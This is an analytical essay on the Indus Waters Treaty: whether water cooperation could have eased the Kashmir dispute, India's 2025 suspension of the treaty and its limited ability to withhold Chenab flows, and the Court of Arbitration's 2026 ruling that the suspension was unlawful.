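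Dividing the rivers fits the claim well because it removed most of the shared work through which engineers, officials and farmers might have developed wider ties. Article XI fits less well because, although it made the treaty acceptable to both governments, it didn't prevent the meeting at Murree or the talks of 1962–63. India and Pakistan could, in principle, have reserved their claims to Kashmir and still run dams together.

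The record of 1963 also suggests that linking water to politics would not have worked better. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, visited both countries that April and described a vicious circle to Kennedy (Rostow 1963, *Memorandum From the Department of State Counselor*). Neither leader could accept the political pain of compromising on Kashmir unless reconciliation brought economic and military benefits, but Pakistan wanted progress on the Kashmir Valley before it would discuss those benefits. Its leaders did not dare to promote them in public or to rally groups with a direct interest in trade, such as those in East Pakistan.

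Rostow's analysis is hard to reconcile with functionalism, which expects agreement on easier subjects to lead to agreement on harder ones. Pakistan feared that agreement on the easier subjects would distract from Kashmir. Rostow proposed negotiating everything in parallel and finalizing nothing until the whole package was ready, the opposite of the Bank's approach to water. The talks collapsed the following month, before anyone could fully test his proposal. Still, the Anglo-American draft had combined territory, troops and water, and it failed in much less time than the separate water negotiations took to succeed.

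The depth of the Kashmir dispute therefore explains the absence of a political settlement better than the treaty's design does. The design matters more in explaining why India and Pakistan never took smaller steps, such as building joint power stations or sharing flood control. A treaty with more shared works might have spread cooperation further, but the two governments might never have signed it, since the World Bank had already tried for joint management and given up.

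### Did the treaty harden the claims to Kashmir?

Haines makes the stronger criticism that the treaty added to the conflict. After giving up the Eastern Rivers, Pakistan depended on the Western Rivers, which reached it through Indian-held land. Pakistani leaders began to speak of these rivers more possessively, and he argues that this intensified their claim to Kashmir.

Plenty of quotations support him. Around the time of the treaty, Ayub said publicly that if the water of the three rivers belonged to Pakistan, the land they flowed through should too. In September 1960 the *Civil and Military Gazette*, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote that "Kashmir and canal water are not two problems but one." In July 1961 Ayub made a similar case to Kennedy, according to The Pioneer's *Ayub Khan, John F Kennedy and the Kashmir chessboard*. He said that Jammu could stay with India, but that Pakistan needed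 "some miles" beyond the Chenab to secure its water. Article XI was meant to rule out using the treaty to make this kind of argument.

India drew the opposite lesson. In 1961 it briefed its diplomats to answer that the treaty's guarantee of water should satisfy Pakistan. In 1963 Nehru complained to the *New York Times* that Pakistan still demanded control of the headwaters despite the treaty.

The quotations show that Pakistani leaders changed their arguments, but they are weaker evidence that the leaders changed their goals. Pakistan had claimed Kashmir for thirteen years before the treaty, mainly because most people there were Muslim. In the University of Bristol briefing, Haines himself reports no evidence that either country's claims on water came primarily from its claims on Kashmir, or the other way round.

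The argument from water could even reduce Pakistan's demands. When Pakistan's foreign minister stressed the importance of the Western Rivers in March 1960, India's high commissioner thought he was hinting at a partition along the Chenab watershed instead of a plebiscite for the whole state. Ayub's request for a strip beyond the Chenab was also for less than all of Kashmir. Haines cites an account that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif suggested the Chenab as a border in 1999, before a military coup ended his talks with India. None of these ideas came close to agreement, but they suggest that the treaty gave Pakistan a new way to define its claim, which might have helped a negotiator in other circumstances.

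### Is the Indus case typical?

Other rivals have cooperated over rivers and nature reserves, and political scientists have studied whether their relations improved afterwards. They call the idea that such cooperation can improve relations "environmental peacemaking". *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics* (Ide) traces the idea partly to Haas and summarizes two large studies, *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?* (Ide, 2018) and *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking* (Ide and Detges, 2018).

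| | Ide | Ide and Detges |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1946–2010 | 1956–2006 |
| Sample | 3,164 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year; a structured comparison of 20 cases; six case studies | Pairs of states that share a river basin |
| Measure of cooperation | Signing a water or conservation agreement with concrete provisions for working together | Number of friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years, such as scientific exchanges |
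| Measure of peace | Reconciliation between rivals in the next five years | A move up a five-step scale, from severe rivalry to a community of states that no longer expect war |
| Main finding | Reconciliation became significantly more likely | A move up the scale became more likely |
| Result for hostile pairs | No effect unless reconciliation had already begun | A positive link, but not statistically significant |

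The second study fills two gaps in the first. Ide and Detges counted what states did, because governments can sign an agreement and ignore it. They also studied friendlier kinds of peace as well as the end of rivalry. Both studies found that other influences mattered more than environmental cooperation. In the second, these included the spread of democracy to both states and upheavals in world politics such as the end of the Cold War.

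Neither study fully solves the problem of reverse causation. Governments that have already decided to make peace may start with a water agreement because it is easier than a border treaty. The agreement then comes before the peace without causing it, so counting only earlier cooperation does not rule this out. Detges and Ide (2019), in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*, acknowledge the problem and suspect that water cooperation is partly a cause of better relations and partly a sign of them.

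Ide's case studies give mixed evidence on whether cooperation over water leads to peace. Turkish and Syrian leaders first decided to improve relations, in the early 2000s, and then used a "Friendship Dam" on the Orontes to demonstrate it. Their cooperation broke down when Syria's civil war began in 2011. Israel and Jordan had coordinated over water in the 1980s, before their peace talks, and in the 1990s their negotiators often turned to water to make progress when other subjects were stuck. This is better evidence that cooperation contributed to peace, although the political climate had already improved.

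Ide and Detges note that researchers in the wider literature have often disagreed about the same cases. Some find that cooperation has little effect, and others argue that technical cooperation creates new tensions. In a later review, *The impact of environmental cooperation on peacemaking*, Ide concludes that such cooperation is unlikely to bring about substantial integration between states. Bohmelt and Bakaki (2026), in *Peace treaties, environmental provisions, and conflict recurrence*, examine environmental clauses in peace agreements such as those for Aceh and Darfur. Those clauses are part of settlements of the main conflict, and India and Pakistan never reached such a settlement.

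The Indus outcome fits these findings. India and Pakistan were in acute conflict over territory, and cooperation has no reliable effect on relations between such countries. But relations had been improving when they signed the treaty. Dayal remembered that people in Pakistan, who had once booed his official car, now clapped as it passed. If cooperation can make a reconciliation last once it has started, the treaty had some chance of doing so in 1960. However, the improvement had not extended to the Kashmir dispute, and Ide finds the effect most likely five to ten years after cooperation begins. India and Pakistan were fighting again by 1965, the start of that period.

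## What did India suspend in 2025, and why then?

India considered suspending the treaty after the attack on its parliament in 2001, and again in 2016 after an attack in Kashmir, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "water and blood cannot flow together". *Can India Cut Off Pakistan's Indus River Lifeline?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that 2025 was the first time India followed through. By then the two countries had dropped several of the routines that had kept the treaty working through earlier crises.

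### The approach to April 2025

In May 2002 the Commission held its yearly meeting in Delhi while the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other at the border. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) reports that it has held no formal annual meeting since 2022. The inspection tours had ended in 2019. The two countries therefore went through 2023 and 2024 without a meeting or a tour before the suspension, though neither had renounced any part of the treaty.

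India had also sent Pakistan formal notices in January 2023 and August 2024 seeking changes to the treaty, which the two governments can amend only by agreeing on another treaty. The first notice came ten months after the World Bank let the Neutral Expert and the Court of Arbitration proceed in parallel, over India's objections. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner in Pakistan, said India's requests cited climate change, newer dam-building technology and the decline in relations (Krishnan, 2026, *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*). The treaty gave Pakistan most of the basin's water, so Pakistan had little to gain from renegotiating it, and no negotiations followed.

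### The attack and the announcement

On 22 April 2025, gunmen fired on tourists in a meadow near Pahalgam, a resort town in Indian-administered Kashmir, killing 25 Indians and one Nepali. CSIS attributes the attack to the Resistance Front, a militant group that opposes Indian rule in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, announced the response the next evening. According to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Special briefing by MEA* (2025), India would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism. India also closed the land crossing at Attari, cancelled one class of visas, expelled Pakistan's military advisers and reduced the two high commissions from 55 staff to 30. Misri took no questions, so nobody could ask what would prove that Pakistan had met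 the condition.

On 24 April Debashree Mukherjee, the senior official in India's water ministry, wrote to her Pakistani counterpart (Biswas and Tortajada, *Quo Vadis Indus Water Treaty?*, 2025). Her letter gave a longer list of reasons. She cited "significantly altered population demographics" and the need for clean energy, and accused Pakistan of breaking the treaty by refusing to negotiate (Rediff, 2025). She also complained that insecurity in Kashmir had "directly impeded" India's use of its treaty rights (*Indus Waters Treaty will be held in abeyance, India tells Pakistan*, in the Indian weekly Organiser, 2025). Misri's condition concerned terrorism alone, so most of these complaints would remain even if Pakistan met it.

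Pakistan's National Security Committee replied the same day, in a statement published by Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025). The committee expressed concern at the tourists' deaths and said that, without a credible investigation, the attempt to link Pakistan to them was frivolous. It also said that the treaty has no provision for unilateral suspension, and that Pakistan would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as "an Act of War". The warning covered only the water, so India could withhold data and skip meetings without triggering it. Pakistan also halted all trade, closed its airspace to Indian airlines and claimed the right to hold its other agreements with India in abeyance.

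India launched missile strikes on Pakistan on the night of 6–7 May. Modi had just announced that he would stop India's water from flowing across its borders, according to Chatham House's *Urgent mediation to save the Indus Waters Treaty could be a route* (2025). India had suspended the treaty two weeks before the fighting began and kept it suspended after the fighting ended on 10 May. The two countries had kept the treaty through their earlier wars.

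### What stopped, and what kept flowing

In June 2025 India's foreign ministry said that, while the abeyance lasts, India is "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations", as quoted in IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026). India stopped sending river data, meeting in the Commission and giving notice of its works. It also left the Neutral Expert's proceedings. Pakistan's commissioner still writes to his Indian counterpart.

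CSIS suggests that withholding data could be India's strongest form of leverage for now, because Pakistan uses the information to manage its canals and prepare for floods. It is also the easiest to use, since it requires no dam. An irrigation official quoted in Dawn's *Pakistan demands explanation over drop in river flows* said that sudden releases without warning had already caused difficulties during the 2025 floods.

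Most of the water kept flowing to Pakistan. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reported in September that India could use little more of the Western Rivers without new reservoirs. Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, likewise found that the suspension had given India more freedom to operate, but that India could not yet store or divert water on a large scale.

India has used that freedom mainly on the Chenab. It flushed silt from the reservoirs at Baglihar, Salal and Dulhasti, and it sped up work on the Pakal Dul, Kiru, Kwar and Ratle plants, which will have a combined capacity of 3,014 megawatts. Ranjan (2026) writes in *A Year After the Pahalgam Terror Attack* that Pakal Dul and Kiru alone could raise Jammu and Kashmir's hydropower capacity by 46 per cent, to 5,164 megawatts, by the end of 2026.

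### What India can withhold now

An August 2025 analysis in Dawn compares each river's flow with the water India's plants can hold back. The Indus carries about 75 billion cubic metres a year, and the two Indian plants on it can store 0.02 billion, or a few hours of flow. The Jhelum carries about 27 billion, and India can store 0.06 billion. Pakistan's Tarbela and Mangla reservoirs can absorb disturbances of that size.

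Pakistan has no such buffer on the Chenab, where India can store about 0.1 billion cubic metres of water. How long India could hold the river back depends on the season. The table assumes that the storage starts empty and that all the water reaching Marala, where the Chenab enters Pakistan's canal system, first passes the Indian dams. Flows are in cusecs (cubic feet per second).

| Flow at Marala | When | Time to fill India's storage |
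|---|---|---|
| 50,000 cusecs | Late May 2025, before the disruption | About 20 hours |
| 20,930 cusecs | Early May 2026, before the flow dropped | About 2 days |
| 7,000 cusecs | A dry spell in winter | Nearly 6 days |

Once India's reservoirs on the Chenab are full, the rest of the water has to flow downstream. India can therefore change when the water reaches Pakistan, but with its present dams it cannot noticeably reduce the yearly total.

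In one such episode, reconstructed by Dawn, the flow at Marala was steady at about 50,000 cusecs on 27 and 28 May 2025. It rose sharply over the next two days as India emptied reservoirs to flush out silt, then fell sharply on 31 May and 1 June as India refilled them. By 2 June the flow was back to normal, and Pakistan had received the same amount of water overall. Lafitte had allowed India to flush Baglihar during the monsoon, when the river is high enough to hide the effect. This time India flushed in late spring without notice, and Pakistan's canal managers had to discover the change from their own gauges.

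### What timing can do to farmers

The Indus system waters more than 90 per cent of Pakistan's crops, according to CSIS, and farming employs 37 per cent of the country's workers. Many farmers get canal water in fixed turns on a ten-day cycle, so a farmer whose turn comes when the canal is low may have to wait for the next cycle. The missing water may reach Pakistan later that week, but it would then go to other farmers.

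Dawn's worst case is a two-day flush in the dry months from November to January. The river would surge and then shrink to a trickle for about a week while the reservoirs refilled. Something milder seems to have happened that December. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the Chenab had shown "unusual, abrupt variations" between 7 and 15 December and accused India of "weaponizing water", DW reported. Khalid Khokhar, who leads a farmers' association, told Dawn he had heard that several growers could not finish the first watering of their wheat. His account is evidence of some harm, but it is second-hand and gives no acreage, so we can't tell how much.

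The flow dropped again on 2 May 2026, from about 20,930 cusecs to 9,037, according to The News' *Sharp drop in Chenab flows raises treaty concerns, threatens Kharif crops* (2026). If India was holding back the difference of nearly 11,900 cusecs, its empty storage on the Chenab would have filled in about three and a half days. That is a short interruption, but it came as farmers were preparing their summer crops.

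Pakistan can soften these shocks. In 2025 its river authority released extra water from Mangla to farms whose canals can draw on both the Jhelum and the Chenab. Dawn recommends live river gauges and a rota that slides forward when the river drops, so nobody loses a turn. Neither measure needs a new dam, but they would help much less in a long interruption, because Pakistan's dams can store only about 30 days of the Indus's flow, according to a think-tank report covered in Dawn's *Danger looms as India can manipulate Indus flows*.

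### What India could withhold in ten years

Estimates of how much water India would have to capture to stop the Western Rivers vary widely, partly because some of their water enters downstream of Indian territory. The Wire, an Indian news site, puts the figure at about 40 billion cubic metres a year. Even this low estimate is four times the capacity of India's Bhakra dam on the Sutlej, and The Wire expects another dam of that size to cost at least $5 billion. *Blood and Water Cannot Flow Together* (2025), from the Pakistani think tank Jinnah Institute, starts from 117 billion cubic metres and calculates that India would need to add storage equal to 30 Tehri dams every year, when a single dam of that size takes nearly a decade to build. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, notes that the Indus and Chenab run through steep, narrow gorges with no flat land for large reservoirs.

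CSIS expects the hydroelectric plants India is now building to add only marginally to its water storage, with some unfinished until 2032 or later. A larger dam at Sawalkot on the Chenab, which India put out to tender in 2026, may take about nine years to build, according to The Pioneer's *NHPC invites tenders for mega dam on Chenab* (2026). Hydroelectric plants also have to release water to generate power, so using them to withhold water from Pakistan would leave Indian customers with less electricity.

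India's control over the timing of the flow could grow much sooner. Even under the treaty, India could build 4.4 billion cubic metres of storage on the Western Rivers. A reservoir on the Chenab with a tenth of that capacity could hold back the river's 7,000-cusec winter flow for about 26 days. The effect on the yearly total would still be small, but Pakistani farmers could lose several irrigation turns in a row. Pakistan is studying a 220-billion-rupee dam of its own on the Chenab that could absorb such shocks, but it too would take many years to build.

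A tunnel could permanently divert water from the Chenab to the Beas, one of the Eastern Rivers. NHPC, India's state hydropower company, invited bids for the project in May 2026. Its *Notice Inviting E-Tender* (2026) gives a cost of 23.5 billion rupees and a construction time of 49 months. Counterview (2026) describes a 19-metre barrage at Koksar, in the state of Himachal Pradesh, and an 8.7-kilometre tunnel. The project would take water from the Chandra, a major tributary of the Chenab, so it could not capture water that joins the Chenab further downstream.

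NHPC cancelled the tender after three days. SANDRP, an Indian group that monitors dams, says in *Chenab-Beas Link Tunnel* (2026) that the project lacked the environmental, forest and tribal clearances that Indian law requires. But the next day officials told Pargal that the government had approved the project, along with a smaller tunnel to carry silt past the Salal dam (*Govt clears work on two major infra projects over Chenab*). On 29 May NHPC advertised nearly identical works as the "Link-3 Project", a title that names neither river, with bids due by 19 June, according to the listing site InfraLens (2026). If construction began in early 2027 and kept to the original schedule, India could finish the tunnel in 2031. The tunnel might divert only a modest amount of water, but Pakistan has said it would treat a diversion as an act of war.

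### Why India acted in 2025

India suspended the treaty when it did because of the Pahalgam attack. Officially, India says the treaty gives it leverage over Pakistan's support for militants, and Bisaria makes the same argument. But leverage works only if Pakistan believes it can get the treaty back by changing course, and Indian leaders have undermined that belief. In an interview that Ranjan cites, Amit Shah, the home minister, said the treaty "will never be restored". Bisaria himself expects that India will not revive it "in its present form". India has also set no test for whether Pakistan has met its condition. An opinion article in The Week (2026) calls the suspension more of a political signal than an immediate hydraulic weapon. That fits the record better than the leverage account does, since the suspension could punish Pakistan however Pakistan responded.

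India did not suspend the treaty after the attacks of 2001 and 2016, so the 2025 attack alone does not explain the suspension. One difference is that by 2025 India had spent more than two years asking for new terms without success. Mukherjee's letter is the best evidence that this grievance mattered, because it mentions clean energy and Pakistan's refusal to negotiate, which India had no need to raise if it was responding only to terrorism. Officials may have added those points to strengthen India's legal case, but the notices of 2023 and 2024 show that the complaints were older than the attack.

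Climate change is a weaker explanation. The basin lost about a quarter of its permanent snow and ice between 2001 and 2021, and the 1960 treaty makes no allowance for that. But the loss took decades, so it does little to explain why India acted in 2025. The usual remedy would also be to share more data, but India stopped sharing any. Ali lists glacier monitoring and flood forecasting among the subjects the two countries could cooperate on without settling anything else.

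The energy argument is more persuasive. Jammu and Kashmir has developed about 3,540 megawatts of an estimated 18,000 megawatts of hydropower potential, and the suspension lets India build there without sending Pakistan its designs and waiting for objections. India has acted on this since 2025, but it is not known whether this argument influenced the cabinet the day after the attack.

Domestic politics probably made the choice easier. The article in The Week lists signalling to a domestic audience among India's motives. Indian television channels presented the dip in the Chenab in May 2025 as proof that India could shut off Pakistan's water at will. India announced the suspension in one evening, and no Indian farmer lost water because of it. But India took diplomatic risks. CSIS warns that Bangladesh and Nepal may now doubt India's commitments on the rivers they share with it, and that China,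 which is upstream of India, could follow India's example.

In 2002 Chakravarty threatened to cut off Pakistan's water, which India could not do then and still could not do in 2025. Suspending its treaty duties let India act on that threat without building anything first. The attack gave India an occasion to do so, and the failed attempts at renegotiation had already left it with less reason to protect the treaty. Without cabinet records, nobody can say how much each motive counted.

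### Where the two governments stand

Pakistan says the treaty is fully in force and has taken its case to the United Nations. In June 2026 Dar wrote to the president of the Security Council about India's "continued illegal actions", and in September Pakistan circulated a letter citing a new ruling by the Court of Arbitration. Uttam Kumar Sinha, an Indian analyst, told Business Standard (*The river in between*, 2026) that such appeals win Pakistan sympathy, and with it aid and political support, even if they produce no binding result.

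India rejected both letters and has not softened its condition. Foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal said in June 2026 that the treaty would stay in abeyance until Pakistan "completely stops cross-border terrorism". Taken literally, this is harder to satisfy than Misri's 2025 wording, because a government can stop supporting militants and still fail to prevent every attack. But Jaiswal may have been speaking loosely, since the ministry has also kept using the original phrase.

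India and Pakistan had an opportunity to talk in November 2026, when Musadik Malik, Pakistan's climate minister, came to Delhi for a forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group to which both countries belong. He was perhaps the first Pakistani minister India had invited since the fighting, according to The New Indian Express' *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged* (2026), but India stressed that it had invited every member. On 20 November Jaiswal said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position. Two days later, reporters asked Malik about his threat in June to "cut off that hand" that tried to take Pakistan's water. He said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him to bilateral talks, but that it had not done so, according to The New Indian Express' *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

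## Was the suspension lawful, and has the ruling changed anything?

India and Pakistan can end the treaty only by mutual agreement. Under Article XII, in the text that the University of Oregon reproduces, the two governments may modify the treaty by ratifying another one. Otherwise its provisions continue "in force until terminated by a duly ratified treaty" between them. The article sets no expiry date and gives neither country a right to withdraw or suspend. In May 2025, a day after meeting Modi, World Bank president Ajay Banga said, "There is no provision in the Treaty to allow for suspension." The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) quotes his remark.

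Article XII does not fully settle the question, because general international law lets a state suspend a treaty in a few situations even when the treaty has no clause for it, for instance when the other side has seriously broken it. India never said which rule it relied on. It used the word "abeyance", which has no set meaning in the law of treaties, and did not defend the decision before any tribunal. The Court of Arbitration therefore pieced together India's case from Indian letters and public statements. On 31 August 2026 the Court unanimously rejected every ground it could find for the suspension and ruled that the treaty remains fully in force. India dismissed the ruling the same day.

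### Could India suspend the Court along with the treaty?

The Court first had to decide whether it could continue, since its powers came from the treaty that India claimed to have put aside. In May 2025 it asked both governments for their views, and only Pakistan replied. On 27 June its five members unanimously held that abeyance did not affect their legal power to hear the case.

The Court relied partly on the treaty's purpose, reasoning that its compulsory procedures for settling disputes would be of little use if the losing side could halt a case by suspending the treaty. The Court also applied a settled rule that a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on the facts on the day the case begins, which here was 19 August 2016, so later acts by one side cannot remove that jurisdiction.

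One of the precedents was awkward for India. In 1972 the International Court of Justice ruled in a case between India and Pakistan over the powers of the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The judges said a "merely unilateral suspension" could not disable a treaty's dispute-settlement clauses, because one purpose of such clauses may be to test whether a suspension is valid. Otherwise a state could suspend a treaty and then argue that nobody had the power to judge the suspension.

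The Court applied the same reasoning to the Neutral Expert, Michel Lino, who had refused India's request for a suspension ten days earlier. India was not entitled to stop his proceedings just because it had started them. The Court noted that at the International Court of Justice, too, a respondent can insist on finishing a case that its opponent wants to drop. The Court saw no need yet to decide what "abeyance" meant or whether India could justify it, according to *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025), a press release from the Court's secretariat, the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

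Pakistan asked for an answer to that question too. The Court held a three-day hearing that ended on 28 April 2026, and India did not respond to its invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

### India's complaints about Pakistan

CounterVortex's *Victory for Pakistan in Indus waters dispute* reports that the Court first found that "abeyance", India's term, could only mean that India had unilaterally suspended or ended the treaty. The Court then looked for a rule that allowed this. Neither country has joined the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codified most of treaty law, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law.

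India's broadest claim was that its sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its own affairs, entitled it to suspend the treaty. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) quotes the Court's answer that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty because it is sovereign. All states must keep their agreements, a principle called *pacta sunt servanda*. Pakistan had argued earlier that both countries used their sovereignty when they signed the treaty.

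The accusation of terrorism is more serious. It fits the doctrine of material breach, which lets a state suspend a treaty if the other side violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. *Indus Waters Treaty – Legal analysis and dispute settlement mechanism* (2026), an article in Jamaica's Gleaner newspaper, bases the argument on the preamble, where the two governments refer to "goodwill and friendship". India's embassy in Bhutan has posted much the same text on its website, so the article is probably close to the government's view. Nihar Kulkarni, a doctoral researcher writing for the Institute of New Europe, appeals to good faith instead. He argues that a state which sponsors attacks on its treaty partner's civilians misuses the law when it invokes the treaty's protection.

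The Court called the allegation serious but held that, even if true, it would not be a material breach of this treaty, which deals only with water. Article XI supports the Court by confining the treaty to water use and related matters. The preamble's phrase "goodwill and friendship" describes the spirit in which the two governments were fixing their rights in 1960. If it obliged them to stay friends, either could have left the treaty during any of their wars. None of this answers Kulkarni's moral objection, because the Court did not decide whether Pakistan had sponsored the attacks.

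India also said insecurity in Kashmir had kept it from using its rights on the Western Rivers. The Court found no evidence of this, and noted that India had built many hydroelectric plants there and was building more.

In its letter of 24 April 2025, India also claimed that Pakistan had breached the treaty by refusing to renegotiate it. The Court found that the treaty obliges neither side to negotiate amendments, and that the correspondence showed Pakistan was willing to discuss some. Pakistan's water secretary had written on 8 May that "at no point has Pakistan refused to engage". But Pakistan can engage indefinitely without agreeing to anything. India's underlying problem is Article XII, which makes the treaty permanent and means India can get new terms only if Pakistan, which benefits from the current ones, agrees. This gives India a good reason to want a different treaty, but no legal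 power to suspend the current one.

India's foreign secretary also accused Pakistan that May of "deliberately creating legal roadblocks" to Indian projects. The Court replied that the treaty gave India limited rather than absolute rights on the Western Rivers, and gave Pakistan a procedure for objecting. India had not alleged that Pakistan abused that procedure, and the Court found nothing in the Commission's records to show that Pakistan had broken the treaty by using it.

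### Changed times, war and retaliation

A state can sometimes escape a treaty under the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. India cited population growth, energy needs, better dam technology, terrorism and the climate. The Court held that each of these failed at least one part of the test.

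In *The Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration between India and Pakistan*, Pratap (2026), a law professor in New Delhi, reached a similar view of the terrorism argument. He thinks India would have to prove that the absence of terrorism was an essential basis of the 1960 bargain, which it has not clearly claimed. He also cites the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on a Danube dam project, in which the judges said the plea should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

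Climate change seems to be India's best candidate, since the negotiators made no allowance for shrinking glaciers, but the argument is weakened because the treaty divides rivers rather than fixed volumes of water. If the Chenab carries less water, India must still let it flow, and Pakistan bears most of the loss. India would have a much better argument if the treaty had promised Pakistan a set quantity each year.

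War can also suspend some treaties. Pakistan told the Court that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, lists agreements on shared rivers among those that normally continue during armed conflict. The Court held that the two countries were not in an armed conflict at the time of its award, and that the treaty would continue through one, as it had through earlier conflicts since 1960. Article X covers the possibility of a large international war preventing Pakistan from importing building materials before 1965, and even then it provides only for talks about changing the treaty. The timing also counts against a defence based on war, because India announced the abeyance two weeks before the fighting of May 2025.

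India's most promising defence may be that it was taking a countermeasure, though it never raised this argument. A countermeasure is a state's temporary refusal to perform its own duties, meant to push another state into obeying the law. The other state's offence need not concern the same treaty, so this defence avoids the objection that terrorism has nothing to do with water. Pratap suggests that India's refusal to hold Commission talks could be a response to a breach of Security Council Resolution 1373, adopted in September 2001, which forbids states to support terrorism.

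He also lists strict limits on countermeasures. They may be used only to induce the other state to comply, and they must respect fundamental human rights and any dispute procedures between the two states. The Court found that India had not met these conditions. It held that suspending the treaty would impair India's human rights obligations, disable the dispute procedures and prevent India from resuming performance later.

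The last of these findings is easiest to see in the dams. India could restart data exchange or Commission meetings within days, but it cannot easily remove a low outlet from a finished concrete dam. India would have had a better case if it had skipped a meeting and said exactly what Pakistan must do for meetings to resume, though it would still have needed evidence of Pakistan's responsibility. Instead, it claimed to be free of every treaty obligation, and its home minister said the treaty would never be restored. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a measure meant to end when Pakistan complies.

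### Was the Court itself lawful?

India rejects all these findings on the ground that the Court has no legal existence. India's foreign ministry says the World Bank set up the Court "in patent breach of the terms of the Treaty". If India is right about that, the quality of the Court's reasoning is irrelevant.

The Gleaner article gives the fullest version of this case. Only a "dispute" can go to a Court of Arbitration, and the article contends that only the two commissioners together, or the Neutral Expert, can turn a "difference" into a dispute. India's commissioner never agreed and no expert had ruled, so on that reading Pakistan had no dispute to take to a court in 2016. The article also suggests that Pakistan's request for arbitration was itself a material breach that may have made the treaty impossible to perform. That goes too far, because the request did not prevent India from sending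 river data or letting water flow.

The main argument omits a route to court that the article mentions a few paragraphs earlier. Under Article IX, a difference also becomes a dispute if it does not come within the paragraph on Neutral Experts. Pakistan's objections to Kishanganga and Ratle were largely about dam design, which is on the expert's list, so India could plausibly claim that an engineer should decide them. But that paragraph applies "at the request of either Commissioner". Pratap recounts that Pakistan sought an expert in July 2015, India declined to join in appointing one, and Pakistan then withdrew its invitation. The Court concluded in 2023 that the differences had become disputes because no request was pending. India could have kept the case out of court by accepting an expert when Pakistan proposed one.

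SCC Online defends India on other grounds. The treaty bars arbitration while an expert is dealing with a matter, and SCC Online reads this as covering an expert who "is to be appointed", which the treaty does not say. SCC Online also notes, correctly, that an expert's decision on matters within his competence binds any Court. This will limit what this Court can say about Ratle once Lino has decided. But the rule does not prevent a Court from sitting, because it only determines whose decision prevails.

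Some press reports have made India's position sound stronger than it is. ThePrint states that under Article IX, awards are binding only when both countries agree to the tribunal's formation. Article IX has no such condition, and either country can demand a Court on its own if it thinks talks are failing. A separate annexure makes the resulting award "final and binding upon the Parties". ThePrint also reports that India objected to the appointment of the Neutral Expert, but India had asked for one.

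India's absence from the hearings does not make the rulings invalid. Shanthie Mariet D'Souza, a South Asia analyst whom Krishnan interviewed, says it allows India not to recognize them, which may be true politically. But Pratap points out that the International Court of Justice has gone ahead without France, Iran and the United States, and that another tribunal heard the South China Sea case without China. A tribunal must check its jurisdiction carefully when a party is absent, and he finds no "legal infirmity" in this Court's conclusion that a dispute existed. He also contrasts the boycott with the Kishanganga case, in which India took part while maintaining its objections to jurisdiction.

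India can still fairly point out that only the Court itself has ruled on the Court's legality. The treaty gives the Court the power to do so, but India argues that only a properly formed court can use that power. Every tribunal that judges its own jurisdiction has this problem. Letting each government decide whether a tribunal has jurisdiction would be worse, because any government could then avoid compulsory arbitration by deciding that the tribunal had none.

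### The order on Ratle

Along with the August award, the Court issued an interim order on the Ratle plant, to protect Pakistan's position until Lino decides whether the design complies with the treaty. Pakistan asked for five measures and the Court granted three, with changes:

- India may not pour concrete for the dam wall above a set level until 90 days after Lino's final decision.
- The same limit applies to the power intake.
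- India must tell the Court, Lino and Pakistan about any change to its construction schedule until Lino decides.

Lino expects to decide in July 2027, so the limits on concrete would last until about October of that year. The Court can revise them at any time.

Pakistan had to show only that its objections to Ratle's spillway, intake, freeboard and operating pool were plausible and that it needed protection in the meantime, not that the design breaks the treaty. Under India's schedule, most of the concrete would be in place before Lino's decision, and the Court thought that removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be extremely difficult and costly. Lino had seen the same danger in 2025, but said he had no power to stop the work.

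The Court in the Kishanganga case had issued a similar order in 2011. The *Award in the Arbitration regarding the Indus Waters Kishenganga* (2013) records that interim measures under the treaty must be "necessary", which is easier to show than the urgency and irreparable injury that the International Court of Justice requires. It also refers to a principle that a state that keeps building during a case does so at its own risk. India would therefore struggle to complain about the cost if Lino later told it to rebuild part of Ratle.

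India took part in that earlier case and inspected the site jointly with Pakistan. This time it has stopped sharing its schedule. Pakistan cannot readily check how high the concrete has risen, and India has given no sign that it will observe the limits.

### A ruling that nobody can enforce

India gave no sign that the award would change its conduct. The state broadcaster News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026) reported India's position that no ruling by the Court would affect Indian actions on water and infrastructure. The foreign ministry said in its statement on the award that the abeyance remained in force. Former high commissioner Ajay Bisaria told Krishnan that the tribunal "will not alter this trajectory".

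The Court cannot make India comply. A country that wins at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to act on the judgment, although a permanent member can veto the request. The Indus treaty has no equivalent. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, accepts that the award may be impossible to implement, but thinks it gives Pakistan "a moral edge" and will leave India unable to justify itself abroad.

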